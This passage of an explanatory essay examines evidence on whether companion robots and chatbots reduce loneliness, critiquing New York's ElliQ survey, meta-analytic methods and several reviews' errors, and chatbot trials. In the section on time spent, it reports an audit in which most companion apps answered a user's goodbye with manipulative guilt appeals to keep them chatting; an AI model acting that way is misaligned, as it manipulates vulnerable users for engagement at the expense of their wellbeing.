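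People who did not answer the survey had used the robot on fewer days than those who did. If none of the 105 non-respondents felt less lonely, the share who did would fall from 80% of respondents to 50% of all users approached. People who had already given up their robot probably never saw the questions. Kang, Kim and Pelish's *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (2026) found through interviews that ElliQ helped with loneliness, but two of the nine recipients had returned their robots, partly because they worried about privacy.

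The company also had ElliQ itself ask users the questions. In The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), one user, an 84-year-old widow, said the robot had asked whether it could call her Peanut because they were now friends. Users might find it a little awkward to tell such a companion that it had not helped.

New York's figure is also open to regression to the mean, even though it wasn't calculated from before-and-after scores. A user who joined at a low point and feels better a few months later may sincerely credit the robot. The same widow received her ElliQ about six months after her husband's death, when grief often begins to ease. She wondered whether she could have got through that time without it. She may be right to doubt it, but neither she nor the Office could observe how she would have done without the robot.

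The Office could have made a better estimate from questions its local partners already asked. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* quotes two UCLA scale items from an assessment that applicants completed in Dutchess County, about feeling that no one really knows you well and that you are no longer close to anyone. Staff could have repeated these questions after six months, and also asked people who were still waiting for a robot.

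WAMC also spoke to a resident of a senior living facility in Elmira who had started skipping bingo to stay in with ElliQ because she preferred its company to the other players'. She would probably report being less lonely, which would count as a success on a questionnaire about the robot. Whether she was better off depends on how much it matters that she saw less of her neighbours. The Tokyo trial's count of monthly contacts could detect such a change, but the CoBot-I-7 relies on users' own judgement of whether the robot helps them connect with others, and 56% said that it did.

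### ElliQ since the announcement

An earlier randomised trial of ElliQ began in March 2019 and is registered as completed. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults*, a registry entry from a Toronto centre for older people, describes 54 participants aged 70 or over who lived alone in or near centres in Toronto and San Francisco. Half were to have ElliQ for eight weeks while the rest waited for theirs, with the UCLA scale as the primary outcome. The first group would then return the robot and answer the questions again about two months later, so the trial could also have shown how losing it affected people. With 27 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, assuming a standard deviation of 10.

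No results from the trial seem to have reached the debate. Broadbent and colleagues (2024) do not mention the trial and write that randomised trials are still needed. Kang and colleagues (2026) state that nobody had systematically evaluated ElliQ's benefit for older people. In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), Broadbent said that the company had mainly run the survey itself, and that the next step should be a trial with "half with ElliQ and half with something else". The article also says that the survey had randomised controls, but the published paper describes no control group.

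New York did not wait for such a trial before turning the pilot into a regular budget item, which was about $700,000 a year by July 2024, according to The Star. The programme was still offering free robots in March 2026, when roughly 750 of about 900 had been deployed, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). The same article reports that active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for 23 minutes in all. Interactions therefore last 37 seconds on average, and the robot often speaks first.

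In the same month, Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pay for ElliQ. The company's announcement, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), cites a two-county pilot in which 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness. It does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group.

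New York could easily have run a fair test. It had too few robots at first to serve everyone, so it could have enrolled people for all 834 robots and drawn lots to decide who got one first. Once 300 people had their robots, the other 500 or so would have been a comparison group. Comparing the two groups could have detected a difference of about 2 points on the UCLA scale.

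## How pooled effect sizes are made, and why reviews disagree

Few trials of companion robots are large enough to settle a question alone, so reviewers combine them. In a meta-analysis, they search for every trial that measured an outcome such as agitation and average the effect sizes. More than ten teams have done this for companion robots since 2019. Most of their estimates for agitation are close to a third of a standard deviation, but some teams conclude that robots reduce agitation and others that the effect is unproven. Estimates for loneliness vary more, from about a third of a standard deviation to more than one.

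### From several trials to one number

A trial with 400 people estimates an effect more precisely than a trial with 40, so it should count for more. Reviewers therefore give each trial a weight, *w*:

pooled *g* = Σ(*w* × *g*) / Σ*w*, where *w* = 1 / (*SE*² + τ²)

*SE* is the standard error of the trial's own effect size, which is smaller in larger trials. τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects between studies. In the fixed-effect model, τ² is zero, so every trial measures the same true effect and results differ only by chance. In the random-effects model, the true effect varies between trials, as one would expect when nurses lead group sessions with PARO in Norway and residents in Brisbane sit alone with it. Adding the same τ² for every trial makes the weights more equal.

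Suppose three trials find effects of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, with standard errors of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30. Trials of roughly 400, 65 and 50 people would have errors of that size. The table shows three ways of pooling them.

| Method | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed effect | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.39 |
| Random effects, DerSimonian-Laird | 0.44 | −0.04 to 0.91 |
| Random effects, HKSJ correction | 0.44 | −0.56 to 1.43 |

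The large trial has 79% of the weight in the fixed-effect model but only 42% in the random-effects model, where the average doubles because the two small trials count for more. The DerSimonian-Laird method estimates τ² (0.13 here) and then treats it as exactly known, though with three trials the estimate is little more than a guess. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman (HKSJ) correction estimates the error of the average from how widely the results scatter around it, and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one that depends on the number of trials: 2.57 for six, 4.30 for three and 12.71 for two. The correction produces fewer false positives, but with only a handful of trials it can seldom detect a real effect.

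### The effect in the next care home

A confidence interval describes the average effect across settings. A manager who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know what it would do in her own home, which may be better or worse than average. The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting is expected to fall:

pooled *g* ± *t* × √(τ² + *SE*²)

Here *SE* is the standard error of the pooled effect and *t* is the multiplier for the number of trials. With more trials, *SE* shrinks towards zero but τ² doesn't, so a prediction interval stays wide if robots really work better in some places than in others.

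Kim and Jeon, in their review of June 2026, pooled six trials for neuropsychiatric symptoms and found a *g* of 0.44 in favour of robots, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.84 and a τ² of 0.088. Half the width of the interval is 0.405, and dividing that by 2.57 gives a standard error of 0.158. The prediction interval is therefore

0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.158²) = 0.44 ± 0.86

or −0.42 to 1.30, as they report. The average effect is probably above zero, but if true effects vary as much as these six trials suggest, about one new setting in eight would have a true effect below zero.

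All seven prediction intervals in their review include zero, but with so few trials, almost any moderate effect would have an interval that does. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the interval would have excluded zero only if the pooled effect had exceeded 0.86. Prediction intervals also don't correct for bias in the trials, such as lenient ratings by nurses.

### Thirty-four reports and seven outcomes

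Kim and Jeon searched five databases and two trial registers and included 34 reports from 17 countries, with 2,476 participants. Nine of the reports concern autistic children and four concern children in hospital. The 34 reports cover about 27 separate groups of participants, because four come from the large Australian trial of PARO, three from the Norwegian one, two from the Hong Kong trial of the Kabochan doll and two from a Dutch trial with autistic children. Twenty reports had figures that Kim and Jeon could pool. In the table, positive numbers favour the robot.

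| Outcome | Trials | Participants | *g* (confidence interval) | Prediction interval | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
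| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social-communicative skills | 5 | 151 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

Every average favours robots, but only the first is statistically significant. Kim and Jeon also rated no reports as having a low risk of bias, 30 as raising some concerns and four as high risk, mainly because of the lack of blinding.

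The last column of the table uses GRADE, which rates how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and reviewers take off a level for each serious problem, such as bias, disagreement between trials, participants unlike the people in question, or an imprecise estimate. Some of Kim and Jeon's deductions are odd. They marked agitation down for disagreement between trials, although its trials disagreed least, with an *I*² of 29% (*I*² is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain). They made no such deduction for social skills, at 75%, or cognitive function, at 71%. They also made no deduction for imprecision in neuropsychiatric symptoms, where the confidence interval begins at 0.03. If agitation and neuropsychiatric symptoms were rated consistently with the other outcomes, agitation would move up to "low" and neuropsychiatric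 symptoms down to "very low", and no outcome would reach "moderate".

Kim and Jeon then tested their one positive result with leave-one-out checks, repeating the analysis with a different trial omitted each time. The result stayed significant only when they omitted the Madrid trial, which raised the estimate to 0.54. In the other five checks, the *p*-value was between 0.051 and 0.095. Most results with an initial *p* of 0.04 would fail such a test, since leaving out any trial discards data and raises the multiplier from 2.57 to 2.78. The estimate was steadier, falling only from 0.44 to 0.40 without the American trial whose anxiety scores are ambiguous. The evidence was therefore always borderline, but the checks do not show that a single trial produced the effect.

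Anyone who wants to use a figure from this review should check it in the original trial, because the review credits two results to the wrong trials. In their text on neuropsychiatric symptoms, Kim and Jeon credit the Madrid trial with a difference of 5.5 points on the Brief Agitation Rating Scale. Valentí Soler and colleagues did not use that scale in Madrid, and the result comes from the Norwegian trial. Kim and Jeon also credit an Australian result to the Hong Kong trial. A few paragraphs later, in the text on agitation, they credit both results to the right trials.

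Kim and Jeon also name two different sets of four high-risk reports. In the first set, only the Madrid trial contributes to any pooled result, and leaving it out moves the estimate for neuropsychiatric symptoms by 0.10. Yet they write that leaving out the high-risk reports moved no estimate by more than about 0.06. Readers can't tell whether these slips affect only the text or also the calculations. Nine of the 37 results that went into the pools were approximated from graphs or text rather than taken from published tables.

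### A large effect on loneliness

In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) pooled 19 studies of loneliness, which is not among Kim and Jeon's seven outcomes. The studies covered 1,083 older people. The pooled effect was a Cohen's *d* of −0.59, with a confidence interval of −0.92 to −0.26. Cohen's *d* is nearly the same as *g*, and a negative value here means less loneliness. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash call the result robust evidence that social robots reduce loneliness.

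Eleven of the 19 studies had no comparison group. Their average effect was −0.40, compared with −0.88 in the eight controlled studies. Uncontrolled studies would be expected to show larger effects, because their results include improvements the robot did not cause, such as regression to the mean. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous designs capture the true effect better, but a likelier explanation is that a few small controlled studies had extreme results. The τ² among the controlled studies is 1.008, so true effects typically differ between settings by about one standard deviation. One controlled study compared 18 Turkish hospital patients on dialysis who had a robotic cat with 18 who did not, and its effect was 1.9 standard deviations larger than the average for people in their own homes.

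Even the interval for the controlled studies contains a misprint. It is given as −1.71 to 0.042, which includes zero, but the *p*-value of 0.042 implies that it shouldn't, so the upper limit has probably lost its minus sign. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash give no prediction interval. Applying the formula above to their overall result gives roughly −1.7 to 0.5, so the true effect in a new setting could be very large, absent or slightly harmful.

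They also report that robots reduced loneliness more in Japan and Turkey than in the United States, and suggest that Japan's familiarity with robots and Turkey's tradition of communal care may explain the difference. Each country contributed only one study, which is too little evidence for a theory about national culture. The Turkish one is the dialysis study, and the Japanese one followed six nursing-home residents with the robotic dog AIBO for six weeks, without a comparison group.

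To judge study quality, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash used a standard checklist but removed its two questions on blinding and one on allocation concealment. They argue that blinding is practically impossible with robots and that keeping the questions would unfairly penalise valid studies. Fifteen of the 19 studies then scored 16 or more out of 24, which they describe as moderate to high quality. But a lack of blinding can bias results even when blinding is impossible. Allocation concealment is feasible, since it only requires that whoever enrols participants can't foresee which group the next person will join.

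The pooled effect may also be too large because small studies tend to report bigger benefits than large ones. This often happens because small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Reviewers check for these small-study effects with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. If no studies are missing, the small ones scatter widely but evenly around the average. Here the scatter was uneven, and Egger's test for asymmetry was significant (*p* < 0.01).

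Mehrabi and Ghezelbash advise caution about this test because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier, so few studies should find harm. But small studies can show harm by chance. With ten people in each group, a robot that did nothing would appear to increase loneliness by more than 0.4 standard deviations in about one study in five. If the literature contains hardly any such results, some are probably missing.

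*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots with older people who had no cognitive impairment. Too few studies had usable comparison groups, so the reviewers pooled only changes from before to after the intervention. Loneliness improved by 0.35 standard deviations across ten studies, and depression by 0.46 across nine. No study used blinded assessment. On the 15-point depression scale that most of the studies used, the average improvement was 1.3 points, less than the roughly 2 points that Satake and colleagues cite as the smallest change detectable in one person.

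Before-and-after effect sizes are hard to compare with the others. Satake and colleagues divided each average change by the standard deviation of people's changes. Calculated that way, the invented programme that enrolled only people who scored 50 or more for loneliness would show an effect of about 0.6 from regression to the mean, even if its robots did nothing. Most of the real studies probably selected less strictly, so regression to the mean need not account for the whole improvement in the review. The reviewers advise caution about the clinical meaning of that improvement. Their findings also have little bearing on current chatbots, because only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and that study did not report the averages needed for pooling.

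### The same trials, different verdicts

*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo, 2025) compiled the results of 16 earlier reviews, which makes it an umbrella review. One of the earliest, *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (Pu, Moyle and colleagues, 2019), found no significant pooled effect on any outcome. Others are by teams led by Ong, Saragih and Yen. *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* (Noh and Shim, 2023) and *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported significant reductions in agitation and anxiety.

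The next table compares these reviews with the newer ones. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms, so the signs for Kim and Jeon and for Satake and colleagues are reversed. A dash means the reviewers did not pool that outcome.

| Review | Studies included | Agitation | Depression | Loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* | 11 | −0.20 (−0.57 to 0.17) | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) | – |
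| Lu and colleagues | 13 | −0.37 (−0.64 to −0.10) | −0.10 (−0.52 to 0.31) | – |
| Ong and colleagues | 14 | −0.38 (−0.66 to −0.09) | 0.05 (−0.38 to 0.49) | – |
| Saragih and colleagues | 15 | not significant | −0.35 (−0.69 to −0.02) | – |
| Noh and Shim | 10 | −0.31 (−0.62 to 0.00) | −0.27 (−0.54 to 0.00) | – |
| Yen and colleagues (2024) | 8 | – | −0.91 (*p* = 0.026) | −1.21 (*p* = 0.023) |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 | −0.36 (−0.56 to −0.17) | −0.20 (−0.54 to 0.15) | – |
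| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19 | – | – | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.26) |
| Satake and colleagues (before and after only) | 17 | – | −0.46 (−0.60 to −0.33) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Kim and Jeon | 34 | −0.32 (−0.71 to 0.07) | −0.20 (−0.49 to 0.08) | – |

The figures for Ong come from Romeo and colleagues, who print the upper limit for agitation as 0.09. The *p*-value beside it is 0.01, so a minus sign must be missing. For Saragih, they give an agitation effect of −0.09 and an interval of −0.22 to 0.33, which cannot both be right.

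The estimates in the agitation column differ much less than the reviews' conclusions, which differ mostly because of the statistical methods used. Fan and colleagues used a fixed-effect model whenever a test found little disagreement between trials. That is a poor reason to choose the model, because such a test seldom detects real differences among four small trials. Noh and Shim used the DerSimonian-Laird method, and their interval only just reaches significance. Kim and Jeon also used that method in the first version of their paper, then switched to the HKSJ correction. With the same standard error but the ordinary multiplier of 1.96, their interval for agitation would have been −0.56 to −0.08, and they would have reported a significant reduction. The HKSJ correction is more cautious and is the better choice with so few trials. But the data have not become less favorable to robots since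 the earlier reviews, and the best estimate has hardly changed.

### Which trials, and which figures from them

The similar estimates come from partly different trials. Fan's team and Kim and Jeon each pooled four trials for agitation, but only the Norwegian and Australian trials are in both pools. Fan's team added the Australian pain trial and a New Zealand trial with 24 people analysed, while Kim and Jeon added the American and Madrid trials. Kim and Jeon's 34 reports include neither of Fan's extra trials, although both were randomised and published years before the search. Abbott and colleagues pooled only the Norwegian and Australian trials and got −0.32. Much of the agreement between reviews therefore comes from reusing these two trials, so ten reviews provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

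Reviewers can also take different numbers from the same trial. Fan and colleagues took the Australian result for agitation from the paper on cost-effectiveness (3.88 points), not from the main paper by Moyle and colleagues (1.89 points). The standard deviation was about 10, so the effect size for the same residents is 0.39 using the cost-effectiveness paper and 0.19 using the main paper.

The choice of date matters as much in the Norwegian trial, where the benefit appeared three months after the sessions ended. According to *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, the two groups' depression scores had diverged by 2.3 points at week 12 and by 4.2 at week 25. (The *p*-value it lists for week 12, 0.98, is hard to reconcile with a gap of that size.) A reviewer who uses the week 12 result, from the end of the sessions, enters about half the effect of one who uses the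 week 25 follow-up. In their text, Kim and Jeon cite the follow-up results for both depression and agitation.

Errors in copying figures can distort a pooled result more than any of these choices. Romeo and colleagues list a review by Hsieh and colleagues in which robots lowered depression scores by 4.73 points, with a confidence interval of 4.54 to 4.93. On a scale where people's scores typically vary by about 5 points, an interval that narrow would require roughly 5,000 people in each group, but the whole review had 1,712 participants. Someone probably entered a standard error where the software expected a standard deviation, which makes a small trial look far more precise than it is.

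### Counting one trial twice

Researchers often publish several papers about one trial, and a reviewer who treats each paper as a new trial counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a single trial finds an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.30. Its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09. If a reviewer enters it twice as two independent trials, the standard error falls to 0.30/√2, or 0.21, and the interval becomes 0.08 to 0.92. The result is now statistically significant, even though no more residents were studied.

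Fan and colleagues' 15 "studies" are publications from nine trials. Their agitation pool used only one paper from each trial, so the larger number mainly overstates how much research exists. Kim and Jeon set an explicit rule that each group of participants could count only once towards any one outcome, but they still used some of the same scores for two outcomes. For the Norwegian, Australian and American trials, they entered the results for agitation or anxiety in both the agitation pool and the neuropsychiatric symptoms pool.

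This overlap helps to explain why Kim and Jeon's result for neuropsychiatric symptoms differs from those of other reviews. According to Romeo and colleagues, none of the seven earlier reviews that looked at these symptoms found a significant effect, but this is the only outcome on which Kim and Jeon found one. Noh and Shim pooled three trials for it and got a pooled effect of −0.05. Only three of Kim and Jeon's six trials used the NPI. The other three used scales for agitation or anxiety alone, which are narrower than the label "neuropsychiatric" suggests.

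The Cornish trial of robotic pets also pushed the average up, because its effect of 1.05 was the largest in the pool. Kim and Jeon used its confidence interval without correcting for participants living in the same homes. At an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the correction would cut the trial's weight by about a quarter. But the trial cannot fully explain the difference between the reviews, because Fan and colleagues also included it and found a pooled effect of only −0.09.

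Other pools combine trials that differ even more. Two of the seven trials in Kim and Jeon's depression pool enrolled children, one group with autism and one with learning disorders. Their pool for stress and pain combines children having a drip inserted, healthy children under social stress and older adults with chronic distress. Its largest effect, 2.36, is a fall in the stress hormone cortisol among children in an emergency department who met the humanoid robot NAO. Effect sizes remove the original units, so all of these results can be averaged, but the average, 0.53, does not describe the effect of any robot on any particular group of people.

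### Small trials and counted votes

The largest effects in the table come from Yen and colleagues, who pooled eight randomised trials in long-term care facilities and found reductions of 0.91 standard deviations in depression and 1.21 in loneliness. The Tokyo trial of a talking robot found a reduction in loneliness of about 0.27 when divided by the spread of scores at the start. The Tokyo participants lived at home, where robots may do less, and the robots differed. Small-study effects may also have inflated both of the pooled averages. Kim and Jeon's review did not test for such effects because no outcome had the ten trials the test needs.

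Romeo and colleagues tried to settle the disagreements by counting how many reviews favoured robots on each outcome and testing whether the split differed from chance. All eight reviews that covered emotional response and social engagement favoured robots (*p* = 0.007). For agitation, seven of 11 did, a split that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.55).

They state that they counted the direction of each result, whether or not it was significant, but the agitation count does not follow that rule. Their count of seven matches the number of reviews that found a significant reduction or described one in words. By direction, ten of the 11 reviews lean towards robots, and the eleventh, Saragih's, gives contradictory figures. Counting by direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.01 and the opposite conclusion.

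Even a correct count would mean little here, because the 11 reviews draw on many of the same trials and so are not independent. Romeo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their tests to describing how far the reviews agree. They also rated the quality of all 16 reviews as low or critically low.

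## What trials of companion chatbots repeat and repair

The pooled studies of talking machines for older people included only one chatbot built on a large language model, a kind of AI that can converse fluently on almost any subject. Researchers have mostly tested such chatbots on younger people, in a separate set of studies that began to appear around 2024. The participants are typically students or working-age adults who can describe their own feelings, so researchers don't need nurses to assess them. Researchers recruit online, which allows far larger samples than most robot studies had, and they can log every conversation.

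Chatbots are less stable than robots, though. A PARO does much the same things in week ten as in week one, whereas a company can replace the model behind its chatbot in the middle of a trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used an AI model to score 100 other models, released from 2023 to 2025, on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, so results for one year's chatbot may not hold for the next year's.

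### Word games, a stranger and a journal

Most robot trials compared the robot with usual care, so their results mix its effects with those of attention and novelty. Chatbot trials have often used better comparisons. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to text with Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. The games serve as the control, as the disabled seal did in the Australian PARO trial. Like texting with Replika, they involve typing alone at an app that offers something new each day and rewards people for coming back.

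The 155 people who finished answered the 20-question UCLA loneliness scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on an 18-question scale of social health covering friendships, family and belonging. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the confidence interval for a difference extends about 0.3 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a benefit as large as the one in the Tokyo robot trial (about 0.27). The chatbot trial is much better evidence against the large effects that some reviews of robots report.

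The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar on day 14 and gone by day 21. The chatbot may have reminded people of what they were missing, as Baisch and Kolling suggested of their robot dinosaur, or it may have encouraged them to seek company. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on five measures at three or four times each.

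Word games offer no company, so comparing a chatbot with them cannot show whether a person would have helped more. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they had never met, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who texted another person were less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% with the human partner and 2% with the chatbot.

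This comes close to the comparison the Sparrows proposed between a machine and a little human contact. The amount of texting does not explain the result, since Gizmodo reports that students exchanged about eight to ten messages on average with either kind of partner. Pairing the students also causes little statistical trouble. Two people who share a conversation are not independent, but with groups of two the design effect is only 1 plus the intracluster correlation, or 1.1 if that correlation is 0.1.

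However, the stranger was also new to the university and could become a friend in person, an advantage that a volunteer on a telephone line would lack. PsyPost explains that the researchers chose new students because starting university cuts people off from old friends before they have made new ones. That makes them lonely, but also unusually likely to benefit from an introduction. An 85-year-old who cannot leave her flat has fewer chances to make friends this way, and UBC Psychology suggests that chatbots may matter more for isolated older adults, though the trial did not test this.

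In a third large trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

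### Turning the warmth up and down

The trial by Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, repairs two other faults of the robot trials. To vary only how much a chatbot behaves like a friend, the researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to friendly, relationship-seeking behaviour. They added the pattern in different strengths, or subtracted it, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Because they ran the model themselves, no company could update it during the trial.

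The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half discussed British policy. Participants could judge how friendly their chatbot was, but they had no other version to compare it with and could not easily tell which treatment the researchers hoped would work. This comes close to blinding. Like the active and quiet LOVOTs in the RoSELL trial, the five versions isolate one part of the companion's behaviour.

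The table compares people who had a warm version with people who had a cold one.

| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | 7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) |
| Mood after a conversation (0 to 100) | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | 5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
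| Social health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People enjoyed the warm chatbots more than the cold ones, felt a little better after talking to them and wanted to talk to them more, but their emotional and social health was no better. The last two intervals are narrow enough to rule out the small benefits that a trial with 155 people would miss. The warm versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, partly because people tired of the warmth and partly because they came to like the cold versions more. Researchers detected this novelty effect by measuring engagement every day, which few robot trials could do.

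These results show only that a warm chatbot is no better for people than a cold one. To find out whether a month of conversations was better than almost none, Kirk and colleagues compared the participants with 1,506 others from the same pool who talked to the chatbot once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with about the same emotional health as people who had a single conversation (a difference of 0.01, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.07). People who discussed politics ended with slightly better emotional health, which is odd because the researchers had intended politics as a control. The routine of a daily task may have helped, or the two samples may have differed from the start. Kirk and colleagues report the difference for politics as 0.09 with an interval of 0.08 to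 0.25, but one of these figures is probably a misprint, since an estimate should be near the middle of its interval.

### What users report and what they do

Chatbot users rate themselves, so tired nurses can't bias the ratings, but users' gratitude still can. Guingrich and Graziano's version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale is more vulnerable to careless answers than the current one because all 20 of its statements describe loneliness.

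Their trial also shows that users' opinions of a companion can differ widely from other measures. Participants rated how much the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships and how human they thought it was. By day 21 the two ratings had a correlation of 0.71, so people who thought Replika was more human tended to think it had helped their relationships more. But how human they thought it was had no relation to their scores on the social health scale. If the researchers had asked only whether the chatbot had helped, as New York's survey did for ElliQ, they would have found many satisfied users and missed that nothing had measurably changed.

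Guingrich and Graziano take the correlations to mean that people who want company see the chatbot as more human, which makes it affect their relationships with other people more. The researchers randomized who used the chatbot but not how human it seemed to them, so enthusiastic people who rate everything highly could produce the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the idea by making some chatbots friendlier than others. This moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend, but their social health did not change.

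Behaviour is harder to exaggerate than opinion. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to do this after a month as after one conversation, but their figure, 2.02, is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies about 28% did after one conversation, which makes people roughly 1.6 times as likely to do so after a month. When Guingrich and Graziano followed up four weeks after their trial, 14 of 65 Replika users had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. That counts against the fear that companion chatbots are unusually addictive, at least for people who did not choose one.

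Time spent with a chatbot is a worse measure of benefit because the app can influence it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. The messages made people stay longer.

### Heavy users

Newspapers most often repeated the MIT and OpenAI trial's finding that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end. These people also socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers had asked everyone to use it for five minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. They had randomly assigned the voice and the topic but not the time spent, so this part of the trial is observational, and loneliness may have led people to talk for longer.

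Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues make this objection in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025). They give the example of an invented user, Jonny, who starts with the maximum score of 32 on the eight-question loneliness scale, talks to the chatbot a great deal and ends at 22. He has improved but is still lonelier than most people, so they argue that the analysis would count his heavy use against the chatbot. They recommend analysing each person's change in loneliness.

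Their example does not support their conclusion, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for first scores. Participants began at about 18 on average, and the first score predicted the last with a coefficient of 0.88, so someone who began at 32 would be expected to end at about 30. Jonny ended 8 points lower, so his use would count in the chatbot's favour. Analysing the change in score instead would give exactly the same coefficient for use, as long as the first score stayed in the model.

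The objection survives for a different reason. One questionnaire is an imprecise reading of how lonely someone usually is, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference between light and heavy users. Let *r* be the correlation between use and loneliness, the same at the beginning and the end, and *s* the correlation between a person's two loneliness scores. If the chatbot has no effect at all, the analysis will still find a coefficient for use of

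*b* = *r* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*²)

With *r* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.88, *b* is 0.025. The coefficient in the trial was 0.03, and Ophir and colleagues treat coefficients of this kind as roughly equivalent to correlations. A weak tendency for lonelier people to talk more would be enough to produce the headline finding. Ophir and colleagues rightly say that the trial does not show harm and that four weeks at about five minutes a day cannot show safety.

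The results for the randomly assigned conditions have changed too. The version of March 2025 reported that people who used the neutral voice were less lonely than people who typed, by 0.04 with a *p*-value of 0.005. That *p*-value looks too small. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, and if 0.88 is roughly the correlation between first and last scores, the spread that remains after adjustment is

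0.77 × √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.37

With about 327 people in each group, the standard error of a difference is 0.37 × √(2/327), or 0.029. The difference is 1.4 standard errors, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.16. To reach 0.005, the trial would have needed about four times as many people. One possible explanation for the gap is that the analysis counted each participant more than once, much as Bradwell's analysis treated residents of the same home as independent. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of any condition but keeps the finding about heavy users.

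### An hour of relief and a month without change

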